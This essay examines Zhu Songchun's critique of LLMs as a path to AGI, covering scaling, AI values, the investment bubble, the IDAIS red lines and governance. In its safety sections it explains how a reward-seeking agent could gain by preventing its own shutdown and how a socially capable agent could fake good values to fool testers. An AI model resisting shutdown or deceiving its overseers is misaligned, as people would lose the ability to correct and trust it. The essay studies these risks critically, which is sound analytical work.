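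Marcus has a point, which partly supports Zhu. A 2026 agent with memory, tools and a way of checking its results is much more than a bare LLM, so architecture matters. But developers built these agents around LLMs rather than starting again. Proof checkers such as Lean are symbolic programs too, but they can only verify a proof that a person or program has already found.

### Everest and the moon

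By early 2024 Zhu was comparing progress in LLMs to climbing Mount Everest when the goal was to reach the moon, which no amount of climbing can do. The comparison illustrates his view well, but it assumes what he needs to show, which is that further progress in LLMs won't lead to AGI.

The case for building ever larger models rests partly on scaling laws. In a simple form, a model's prediction error is L = E + A × C^(−α), where C is the computing power used in training, E is the error that no amount of computing removes, and A and α are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. If α is 0.05 (an invented but plausible value), ten times more computing multiplies the removable part of the error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which is a reduction of about 11%. Another tenfold increase takes about 11% off what is left. These gains are expensive but predictable, which is why companies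 were willing to pay for them.

A scaling law describes prediction error, so it takes a further argument to show that scaling leads to AGI. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, argues that predicting the next word well often requires reasoning about what the text describes. For example, knowing who committed the crime helps to predict the last line of a detective story. On this view, better prediction should bring better reasoning, and Hannas and colleagues note that successive GPT models did improve on many tests.

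Zhu particularly objects to the idea that general intelligence will "emerge" at a large enough scale. Ma and colleagues cite a good reason for caution: an apparent jump in ability can come from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer has ten parts and counts only if all ten are right. As accuracy on each part goes from 80% to 90% to 95%, the share of fully correct answers goes from 11% to 35% to 60%, so a steady improvement looks sudden. This undermines the claim that abilities appear suddenly, but the steady improvement is real, and supporters of scaling need nothing more. A bigger problem for them is that larger models did worse on 11 datasets that Ma and colleagues also cite, sometimes because the models repeated memorised phrases when instructed to do something else.

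Zhu now has unlikely support on scale from Jared Kaplan, the Anthropic chief science officer who helped make scaling laws famous. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Kaplan wrote that progress in algorithms has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations in training, and public estimates of this computation had typically been too high. Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since researchers need it to find better algorithms.

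Zhu was right that scale alone was not enough, but the better algorithms went into LLMs. At a Beijing conference in June, Luo Fuli, an AI researcher at the electronics company Xiaomi, described Claude Fable 5 as the natural result of continued work on pretraining, data and reinforcement learning, according to 智东西's *智源大会连甩1个大脑3个大模型4个智能体* (2026). Such work improves the existing approach rather than replacing it.

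### Motives and values

Zhu wants an agent's tasks to come from its own values. Ma and colleagues compare this to building with Lego, where a model of the world supplies the bricks and a value system determines what to build, such as a castle. An LLM may have much of the world model, but a user normally has to give it the task.

Part of this complaint is about motives. An LLM does nothing until something prompts it, but this looks more like a product decision than a limit on what LLMs can do. A developer can give an agent a broad standing goal and let it choose its own tasks. TongTong's motives also came from a developer, who decided that TongTong should get hungry and bored.

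The complaint about values is more serious. Hannas and colleagues write that for an LLM, "good" and "bad" are just words to predict, with no framework of values behind them. The way to test this is to train a model on a principle and see whether it follows that principle in situations that look quite different from those in training.

In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues did this with older Claude models. When they trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on stories about AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents explaining how Anthropic wants Claude to act and why. Training on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. The first result is the most interesting because the model practised giving advice and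 then behaved better itself. It moved a small way from knowing to acting, which Ma and colleagues say LLMs can't do by reading.

Jack Lindsey (December 2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Developers can train values into an LLM, but they can't count on those values to hold in every context. Zhu is right to be dissatisfied with that, but he has not shown that his own method does better, because the CUV framework does not specify how to build the value function and outsiders have no comparable test of TongTong.

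### Other people and physical things

In July 2026 Zhu made social intelligence central to his case. He means the ability to work out who is responsible for what, guess intentions, understand what people leave unsaid and take part in complicated joint work. Tencent Technology reports that he considers this the last barrier to AGI and thinks every current large model fails completely at it.

That might have been an exaggeration even in 2023, but the models did make some strange mistakes. In one example from *Brain in a Vat*, Natalie puts a ring in box A and leaves the room, and Michal moves it to box B. ChatGPT correctly said that Natalie would look in box A. In another version Natalie never leaves, so she should know the ring is in box B. ChatGPT again said box A, explaining that Natalie hadn't seen the move. Its answer seemed to follow the usual pattern of such stories rather than the details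 of this one.

LLMs soon improved. In 2024 Winnie Street and colleagues, whose work Hannas and colleagues cite, reported that LLMs matched adults on problems with several layers of belief, such as what Anna thinks Ben wants Carla to know. But a written problem includes the relevant facts and a clear question. In a meeting, people have to notice for themselves that the finance director has gone quiet and that the reason matters. Zhu's claim would be much stronger if he gave LLM agents and TongTong the same social tasks and published the results.

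The evidence on physical tasks is also hard to use. Zhu acknowledges that robots have clearly improved in recent years. In June the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a different institute from Zhu's BIGAI, presented RoboBrain Orca, a robotics system that predicts the next physical state of a scene. BAAI was working with more than 50 companies on it, according to 智东西. That suggests real demand, but it doesn't show how often the robots fail. Zhu's doubts are more plausible for physical tasks than for mathematics, because a robot can't undo a spill and retry over and over.

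### Silicon Valley, Wall Street and Washington

In the January 2025 interview, Zhu also offered an explanation for why so many people disagree with him. He argued that the competition over AI was partly a struggle for control of the narrative. He said Americans had created a "confidence gap" by presenting huge datasets, computing power and advanced chips as barriers other countries couldn't overcome. In his account, companies elsewhere invested timidly or copied American products, while capital flowed to the United States and paid for the next round of research.

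Zhu's main Chinese example was the "Battle of the Hundred Models" in 2023, when companies rushed out imitative LLMs. He thought it wasted resources and produced no core breakthrough. He also said that equating AGI with more data, more computing and larger models made people neglect algorithms, which fits what Kaplan wrote nearly two years later. Although he advocates small data, he then listed China's massive data resources among its advantages in training models.

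In his speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Zhu extended the argument to a "trio" of Silicon Valley, Wall Street and Washington. He argued that AGI suits all three because technology companies need funding, investors need a story about growth, and politicians need a way to compete with China. He said the United States tolerates the resulting bubble because the data centres and talented people will still be there after it bursts, just as fibre-optic cables survived the internet crash.

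The shared incentives are real, but a deliberate American strategy is much harder to establish, because companies, investors and politicians could each behave this way for their own reasons. The comparison with fibre also has a weakness. In his conversation with Marcus, the short seller Jim Chanos points out that data centres need constant spending because equipment breaks and needs replacing or upgrading. Worn-out chips would be less useful to later users than cable already in the ground.

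Zhu defines a bubble as paying too much, too early, for the future value of an immature technology. There is evidence of one. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, but made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, which means costs of about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue (The Next Web, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, November 2026). Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged in two months (Fortune, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*, December 2026). Chanos told Marcus, on a podcast reported by Wallstreetcn, that the largest cloud companies' returns on new investment peaked in 2024. He forecast that if those returns keep falling at the same rate, even the best-placed company will earn less than its cost of capital by mid-2027.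 Chanos is a short seller, who profits when shares fall, so his forecast needs the same caution as a chief executive's.

The revenue also makes it hard to accept Zhu's claim in the speech that AI had not yet achieved large-scale industrial use, since customers are paying one company at a rate of $50 billion a year. They may still be paying less than the technology costs to provide. Marcus expects that problem to get worse, because companies with similar models will have to keep cutting prices.

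None of this can settle whether LLMs lead to AGI. Internet shares crashed in 2000, yet the internet went on to do most of what its promoters had promised. A technology can also be very profitable without being generally intelligent. In the Tencent interview, Zhu says that usefulness and AGI are separate questions and that one can't judge a bubble by share prices alone. But in the speech he treated the turmoil in technology shares as confirmation of his earlier doubts, including those about the technical route. TMTPost's *AI开始挤泡沫* (2026) describes how shares in the Chinese model companies Zhipu and MiniMax fell back from their peaks that summer, but this was a change in investors' valuations, and the models worked as well as before.

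### What other critics would build

Other researchers share Zhu's doubts. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, also thinks that models like ChatGPT won't reach human intelligence. He wants machines to learn how the world changes by predicting an abstract representation of what they see rather than every pixel. Zhu wants a model of the world too, but he would specify much more of its structure in advance and add a value system to choose the goals. Marcus would combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. In 2023 he and Doug Lenat suggested that LLMs could learn from Cyc, Lenat's long-running project to write down common sense in a form computers can reason with. Marcus's proposal is the closest of the three to how developers now use LLMs.

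Hannas and colleagues found similar doubts among leading Chinese scientists, but most of those they quote are less severe than Zhu. Tang Jie, who founded Zhipu, thinks scaling can still go much further but that human-level AI will need a body in the world. Zhang Yaqin, a former president of Baidu, wants to combine large models with knowledge of physical principles. Like Zhu, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences wants a different foundation, but he would copy the brain, using artificial neurons that communicate in timed spikes.

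Hannas and colleagues also picked out 24 Chinese papers that address the shortcomings of LLMs. They chose these as examples from 63 relevant papers, so the list shows that such research exists but not how common the doubts are. Some of the papers try to improve LLMs, as one would expect from researchers who intend to keep using them.

BAAI is the most useful contrast with BIGAI because it works on many of the same problems in the same city. Its founder, Huang Tiejun, agrees with Zhu that static data is not enough and that AI needs to take in several kinds of sensory data in real time. But BAAI's Emu3.5 still uses the basic method of an LLM, predicting the next token (a small unit of data), for text, images and video together. BAAI has since extended the method to brain signals. It is also training a world model called Physis to predict physical states, and its president, Wang Zhongyuan, says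 that existing approaches, including LeCun's, still fall short of a true world model. BAAI expects prediction to achieve much more once machines predict more than words, but Zhu thinks they will still need an architecture and values that prediction can't supply.

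## AI risk, China's strategy and international governance (from 2023)

Since October 2023, senior scientists from China and the West have met at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) to try to agree on what advanced AI must never do. The meetings produce joint statements for governments and developers. Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao founded IDAIS with Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhang Yaqin, the former Baidu president.

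### The red lines

Zhu does not appear to have taken part in IDAIS. He is not among the signatories it lists for its first four meetings, in Oxford (2023), Beijing and Venice (2024) and Shanghai (2025). For the fifth, in London in April 2026, Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names only the four founders, so it doesn't show whether he signed. He could also have attended a meeting without signing anything.

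Many of his Chinese peers did sign, including Tang Jie, Zeng Yi and the leaders of BAAI, which co-hosted the Beijing meeting. The signatory most closely linked to Zhu on the organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, is Yang Yaodong, who signed in Beijing and Venice. Yang runs an alignment laboratory at Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, where Zhu is dean.

The Beijing meeting, in March 2024, produced IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The newsletter AI Safety in China counted 24 expert signatories. They proposed five limits:

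- No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and help.
- No system should act to increase its power and influence unduly.
- No system should substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- No system should be able to carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or similar harm.
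- No system should be able to keep misleading its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other four lines.

To enforce these limits, governments would register the largest or most capable models. Access to global markets would depend on whether a country's rules passed an international audit. Developers would have to show that their systems would stay within the limits. The signatories also asked developers and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

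The first two limits cover behaviour close to what Zhu wants to build. In the CUV framework, an agent chooses its own tasks while its skills and values keep developing. The signatories probably did not mean to ban ordinary learning, since their example of self-improvement is a system that creates others as capable as itself. But someone has to decide where an agent's growth should stop. An agent that values its reputation, as Zhu's second level of values allows, also has a reason to seek influence.

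### "Oppenheimer-style marketing"

In his July 2026 speech in Shanghai, Zhu argued that talk of human extinction was to a considerable extent a marketing strategy of some AI start-ups. He said that the more dangerous a company makes its technology sound, the more powerful it seems and the more investors will pay. His example was Anthropic, which in his account declared its Mythos 5 model too dangerous for the public, used the scarcity to attract investors and then prepared to sell shares at a valuation of a trillion dollars. He said the industry calls this "Oppenheimer-style marketing", after the physicist who led the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb. Zhu added that AI safety and regulation matter, but that he objected to exaggerating the problem into a threat of human extinction.

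This is consistent, since someone can want strict rules against AI-assisted cyberattacks and still think extinction far-fetched. It would be harder to give the speech after signing the Beijing statement, which warns of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". The London statement would suit Zhu better. Its text, reproduced by Zhang's institute at Tsinghua in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), is mostly about cyberattacks and biological weapons, mentions loss of control over AI only as a further risk, and doesn't mention extinction.

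Some analysts share part of Zhu's suspicion. CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua, argues that American talk of "existential risks" from "frontier models" draws attention to Silicon Valley's systems and makes its companies look like both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it.

But many of the people who give these warnings have no AI company to promote. Geoffrey Hinton, who signed the Beijing statement, is a retired professor, and Zeng Yi works for the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s, well before ChatGPT. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* notes that many of the warnings it collects come from speeches to Chinese audiences, which nobody promoted abroad. China's president has also raised the risk of losing control.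 MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American institute that campaigns on extinction risk, quotes Xi Jinping calling for better "measures to forestall loss of control". (Losing control of AI need not mean extinction.)

Some IDAIS signatories, including the founder of Zhipu, ByteDance's head of research and an Anthropic researcher, have commercial interests. The organiser, however, takes no money from corporate AI laboratories.

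A warning from a company with a commercial motive is weaker evidence, but it may still be true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a serious danger is 10%, and that a company would warn of it with probability 0.9 if it were real and 0.6 if it were not. Given the warning, the chance rises only to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.54), or about 14%, so it makes sense to look for evidence from other sources.

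In his speech, Zhu said that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all overseas access to its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national security grounds. The government may have been wrong about the danger or believed the company's publicity, but it was not trying to raise Anthropic's share price. Zhu instead concluded that other countries can't rely on American models and need their own.

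Zhu would do better to argue on technical grounds that LLMs, if they have no motives, are unlikely to want to get rid of us. But people could still misuse them, and the argument doesn't apply to an agent with motives, which is what Zhu is building.

### Safety through values

In his People's Daily essay of October 2026, Zhu expects large numbers of agents with their own consciousness and value judgements to enter human society. He plans to make them safe by giving them good values. According to Guangming Online, his definition of true AGI includes compliance with human ethics. In a January 2025 interview, he presented the Tong Test, which examines both abilities and values, as a proactive answer to problems in AI safety and governance.

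Part of this is sensible, because a test of ability alone could give top marks to an agent that is strong, clever and indifferent to a child near a hot stove. The Tong Test should reveal that indifference because it also tests values. Engineers may also find an agent's values easier to inspect and correct if they are in a separate part of the system. The IDAIS meeting in Shanghai likewise called for systems that are safe by design, rather than ones that developers try to make safe afterwards.

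Including ethics in the definition of AGI doesn't make AI safer, though, because a system with all the abilities but no ethics would be just as dangerous whether or not Zhu called it AGI.

Zhu considers it essential that an agent set its own tasks from its own values, and many safety researchers worry most about this feature. The CUV formula, which adds up future rewards, can show why. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 at every step and the discount γ is 0.99. Its expected future rewards are worth 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. If someone switches it off, it gets 0. Unless its values give enough weight to that person's decision, the agent does better by preventing the shutdown, even if it has no ill will towards anyone.

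Bengio's response is to avoid building such agents. In 2025 he and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world and estimate probabilities but have no goals of its own. It could also check actions proposed by other AI systems, blocking any whose estimated chance of causing serious harm was above a limit, such as 1 in 10,000. But people want AI to do things as well as answer questions, and a developer could turn a good predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next. Still, the proposal challenges Zhu's assumption that general intelligence needs motives, since a system that could explain a disease and find a treatment would be extremely useful even without them.

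In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell would allow machines to act, but he wants them to pursue human preferences while remaining uncertain about what those are. Suppose a robot thinks an action has an 80% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. If the robot asks first, and the owner allows the action only when it is good, the average is 0.8 × 10 = 8. In general, if U is the action's value to the owner, E[max(U, 0)] is never less than max(E[U], 0), so an uncertain robot has a reason to let the owner stop it, whereas a robot that is already sure gains nothing by asking.

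The result assumes that the owner can recognise a bad action, which gets harder as machines become more capable. It also assumes that the robot aims to satisfy the owner's preferences and has no competing preferences of its own. In Zhu's 2022 experiment, the robot scouts had to learn their commander's priorities, which is close to Russell's approach. TongTong is further from it because it acts on its own values.

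Zhu's account of TongTong's upbringing suggests how he might answer Bengio and Russell, though his essay does not do so directly. TongTong is meant to come to share other people's values as its world grows, which Zhu thinks communication, trust and contracts make possible. An agent that really shared a community's values might accept being switched off, much as a good official accepts losing an election.

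The argument is weakest where it moves from understanding values to holding them. A con artist can understand other people's values very well without sharing them. Children also inherit social instincts and spend years too small to do much damage, while an artificial agent may have neither safeguard.

Testing can't fully close this gap, because the social intelligence Zhu wants agents to have would also make them better at faking the right values, since they may work out what the examiners want to see. The IDAIS statement from Shanghai warned that some AI systems already show the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' safety measures. The Tong Test would need some way to compare an agent's behaviour with its actual reasons.

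At the first IDAIS meeting, Bengio said developers should demonstrate that their approach is safe before they train and deploy a system. Russell added that developers who can't do this shouldn't build the system, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. TongTong is a virtual child in a virtual town and not a serious danger, so BIGAI can reasonably experiment with it. Bengio and Russell's standard matters much more for a robot or an agent with internet access.

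### Whose values?

The essay also extends Zhu's U and V systems from agents to countries. He writes that modern China learned science and technology (U) from the West but kept its own values (V), and that today's tension between East and West is mainly a clash of values. On this view, the main disputes over AI governance, including who leads, how to regulate and whose values to use, are essentially problems of coordinating different value systems.

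Zhu criticises unnamed countries for trying to monopolise technical standards through unilateral rules, which divides the world into rule-makers and rule-takers. He wants AI's basic architecture to respect each country's digital sovereignty (its control over its own data and technology) and local values. He proposes that richer countries develop AI jointly with those that have weaker digital foundations, to suit local needs. Zhu calls this "technological empowerment" as opposed to "technological colonisation".

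He has a good case that developing countries should help write the rules. A farmer in Kenya and a software engineer in California may want different things from AI, and the engineer's employer now has far more influence. IDAIS also calls for multilateral institutions and for the benefits to be shared broadly.

But many disagreements about AI are not about values. Governments with very different values can agree that a chatbot shouldn't help someone make a deadly virus and still disagree about whether a safeguard works, which is largely a question for testing. Sovereignty also conflicts with the Beijing statement's international audits, since a country with the final say over its own AI can refuse to let inspectors in.

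The proposal also leaves open whose values an agent would receive. People within a country hold different values, so in practice "local values" could easily mean the government's. For example, a teenager might tell a household agent in confidence that she has attended an illegal protest, which her parents and the police would want to know about. The agent might report her if it respects national sovereignty, but not if it puts her interests first.

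Zhu hasn't proposed a procedure for deciding such cases, or a way for a minority to object to the values its government chooses. His account also combines cooperation with rivalry. He hopes to dispel the myth that one civilisation is superior, but describes competition over AGI as ultimately a competition between cultures.

### The social simulator

Zhu hopes to study such questions with a large social simulator, built by a team he leads at a Peking University institute in Wuhan. According to Guangming Online, it has three layers, for individuals, organisations and society, and is based on real urban districts and de-identified data on millions of people. The developers have used it in Wuhan's East Lake high-tech zone and for shipping at the Three Gorges, for tasks that include easing congestion, giving early warning of risks and assessing policies. In the January 2025 interview, Zhu said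 such tools could make it possible to run experiments in the humanities and social sciences.

Before closing a bridge for repairs, city officials could use one to simulate the traffic and compare several diversions. After the closure, they could check the prediction against the actual queues.

The larger claims are much harder to check. Zhu writes that the simulator has shown Eastern and Western civilisation to be outcomes of the same model under different conditions. But a model with enough adjustable settings can produce many patterns for the wrong reasons, and nobody can rerun 3,000 years of history to see which settings were right. He also says his team will use the simulator to "verify" China's historical experience of many peoples merging into one civilisation. A test should be able to contradict the claim being tested, but the essay doesn't describe a result that would count against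 this account of China's history.

Privacy is another concern, because removing names may not make people anonymous. If each record contained only a neighbourhood (500 options), an age (80), a sex (2) and an occupation (200), there would be 500 × 80 × 2 × 200 = 16 million possible combinations. In a population of one million, many people would have a unique combination, so someone who knew those four facts about a neighbour could find the neighbour's record. Guangming Online doesn't specify which details the simulator holds, who can see them or whether residents agreed. It doesn't define "risk warning" either. The same simulator could perhaps warn of floods and of possible protests by residents, which are very different uses.

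### A national project

Zhu is a member of the CPPCC, the national advisory body, and has used his access to the government to argue for a national AGI effort. In March 2023, at the CPPCC's annual meeting, he proposed giving AGI the status of a modern "two bombs, one satellite", the Mao-era programme that produced China's nuclear weapons and first satellite. In a study of BIGAI that May, CSET reported that he had presented this comparison to high-level state bodies.

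CPPCC members can propose policies but can't adopt them. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, called for attention to AGI and its risks. But many people in China were excited about AI after ChatGPT, so it is hard to know how much Zhu contributed to this. BIGAI's state backing dates from 2020, so it can't be a result of the proposal. Zhu also helped to set up the Tong Class, degree programmes at Peking University and Tsinghua University that train students in AGI research.

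The comparison is a little awkward because Zhu has criticised Oppenheimer-style marketing. He was invoking the nuclear programme's importance rather than its danger, but he too was using the bomb to attract support for AI.

### Western assessments and the funding dispute

CSET's study found that BIGAI had recruited about 30 leading scientists educated at American and British universities, several of whom had trained under US government programmes. CSET considered the project credible because of Zhu's earlier work, his professional network and his openness to other methods. It encouraged American and allied policymakers to follow Chinese AI more closely through open sources. CSET based its assessment on people, aims and research plans, which can show that a project deserves attention but not that it will succeed.

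American politicians were more concerned about who had paid for Zhu's earlier work. In November 2023, Newsweek's *How the U.S. Funded China's AI Ambitions* (Tatlow, 2023) reported that the US government had awarded at least $30 million for research he led. Pentagon funding continued after he had set up a parallel institute near Wuhan and joined a Chinese talent programme. House Republican committee chairs then asked UCLA, the Pentagon and the National Science Foundation (NSF) for documents. Their announcement, *E&C, China Select Committees Launch Inquiry into Taxpayer Funding Streams*, highlighted $1.2 million in naval research grants from 2021, the year after he left.

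The details make some of the accusations less dramatic. The $30 million went to research projects over many years, and the 2021 grants went to a project Zhu had "once led", which doesn't show that he received the money in Beijing. *Republicans Launch Research Security Probe into Former UCLA Scientist* (McKenzie, 2024) dates his entry into the talent programme to 2010. Congress began to worry about such programmes only in 2019, and its ban on funding members of "malign" ones took effect in August 2024. The committees and Newsweek also reported that Zhu had compared AI to the atomic bomb in military importance, but CSET's wording is "importance", without "military". The difference matters because Chinese speakers often use "two bombs, one satellite" for any great national effort in science.

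Fair questions remain about what Zhu disclosed and how carefully the agencies checked. The NSF said it learned of risks from his foreign affiliations only towards the end of his funding. The Pentagon told Newsweek that it had rules on disclosure and conflicts of interest, and that international collaboration also had benefits, including the chance to recruit talent from China. UCLA did not respond to The Washington Times (2024), and neither that newspaper nor McKenzie quotes a reply from Zhu. In CSET's *Pentagon Faces Questions for Funding Top Chinese AI Scientist*, the analyst William Hannas points out that the United States does not embargo basic science in any field.

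In a 2025 profile by Chang Che, Zhu told the Guardian that he left the United States because China had offered him resources he could never have had there. He said he had to take the chance to build the system he had in mind.
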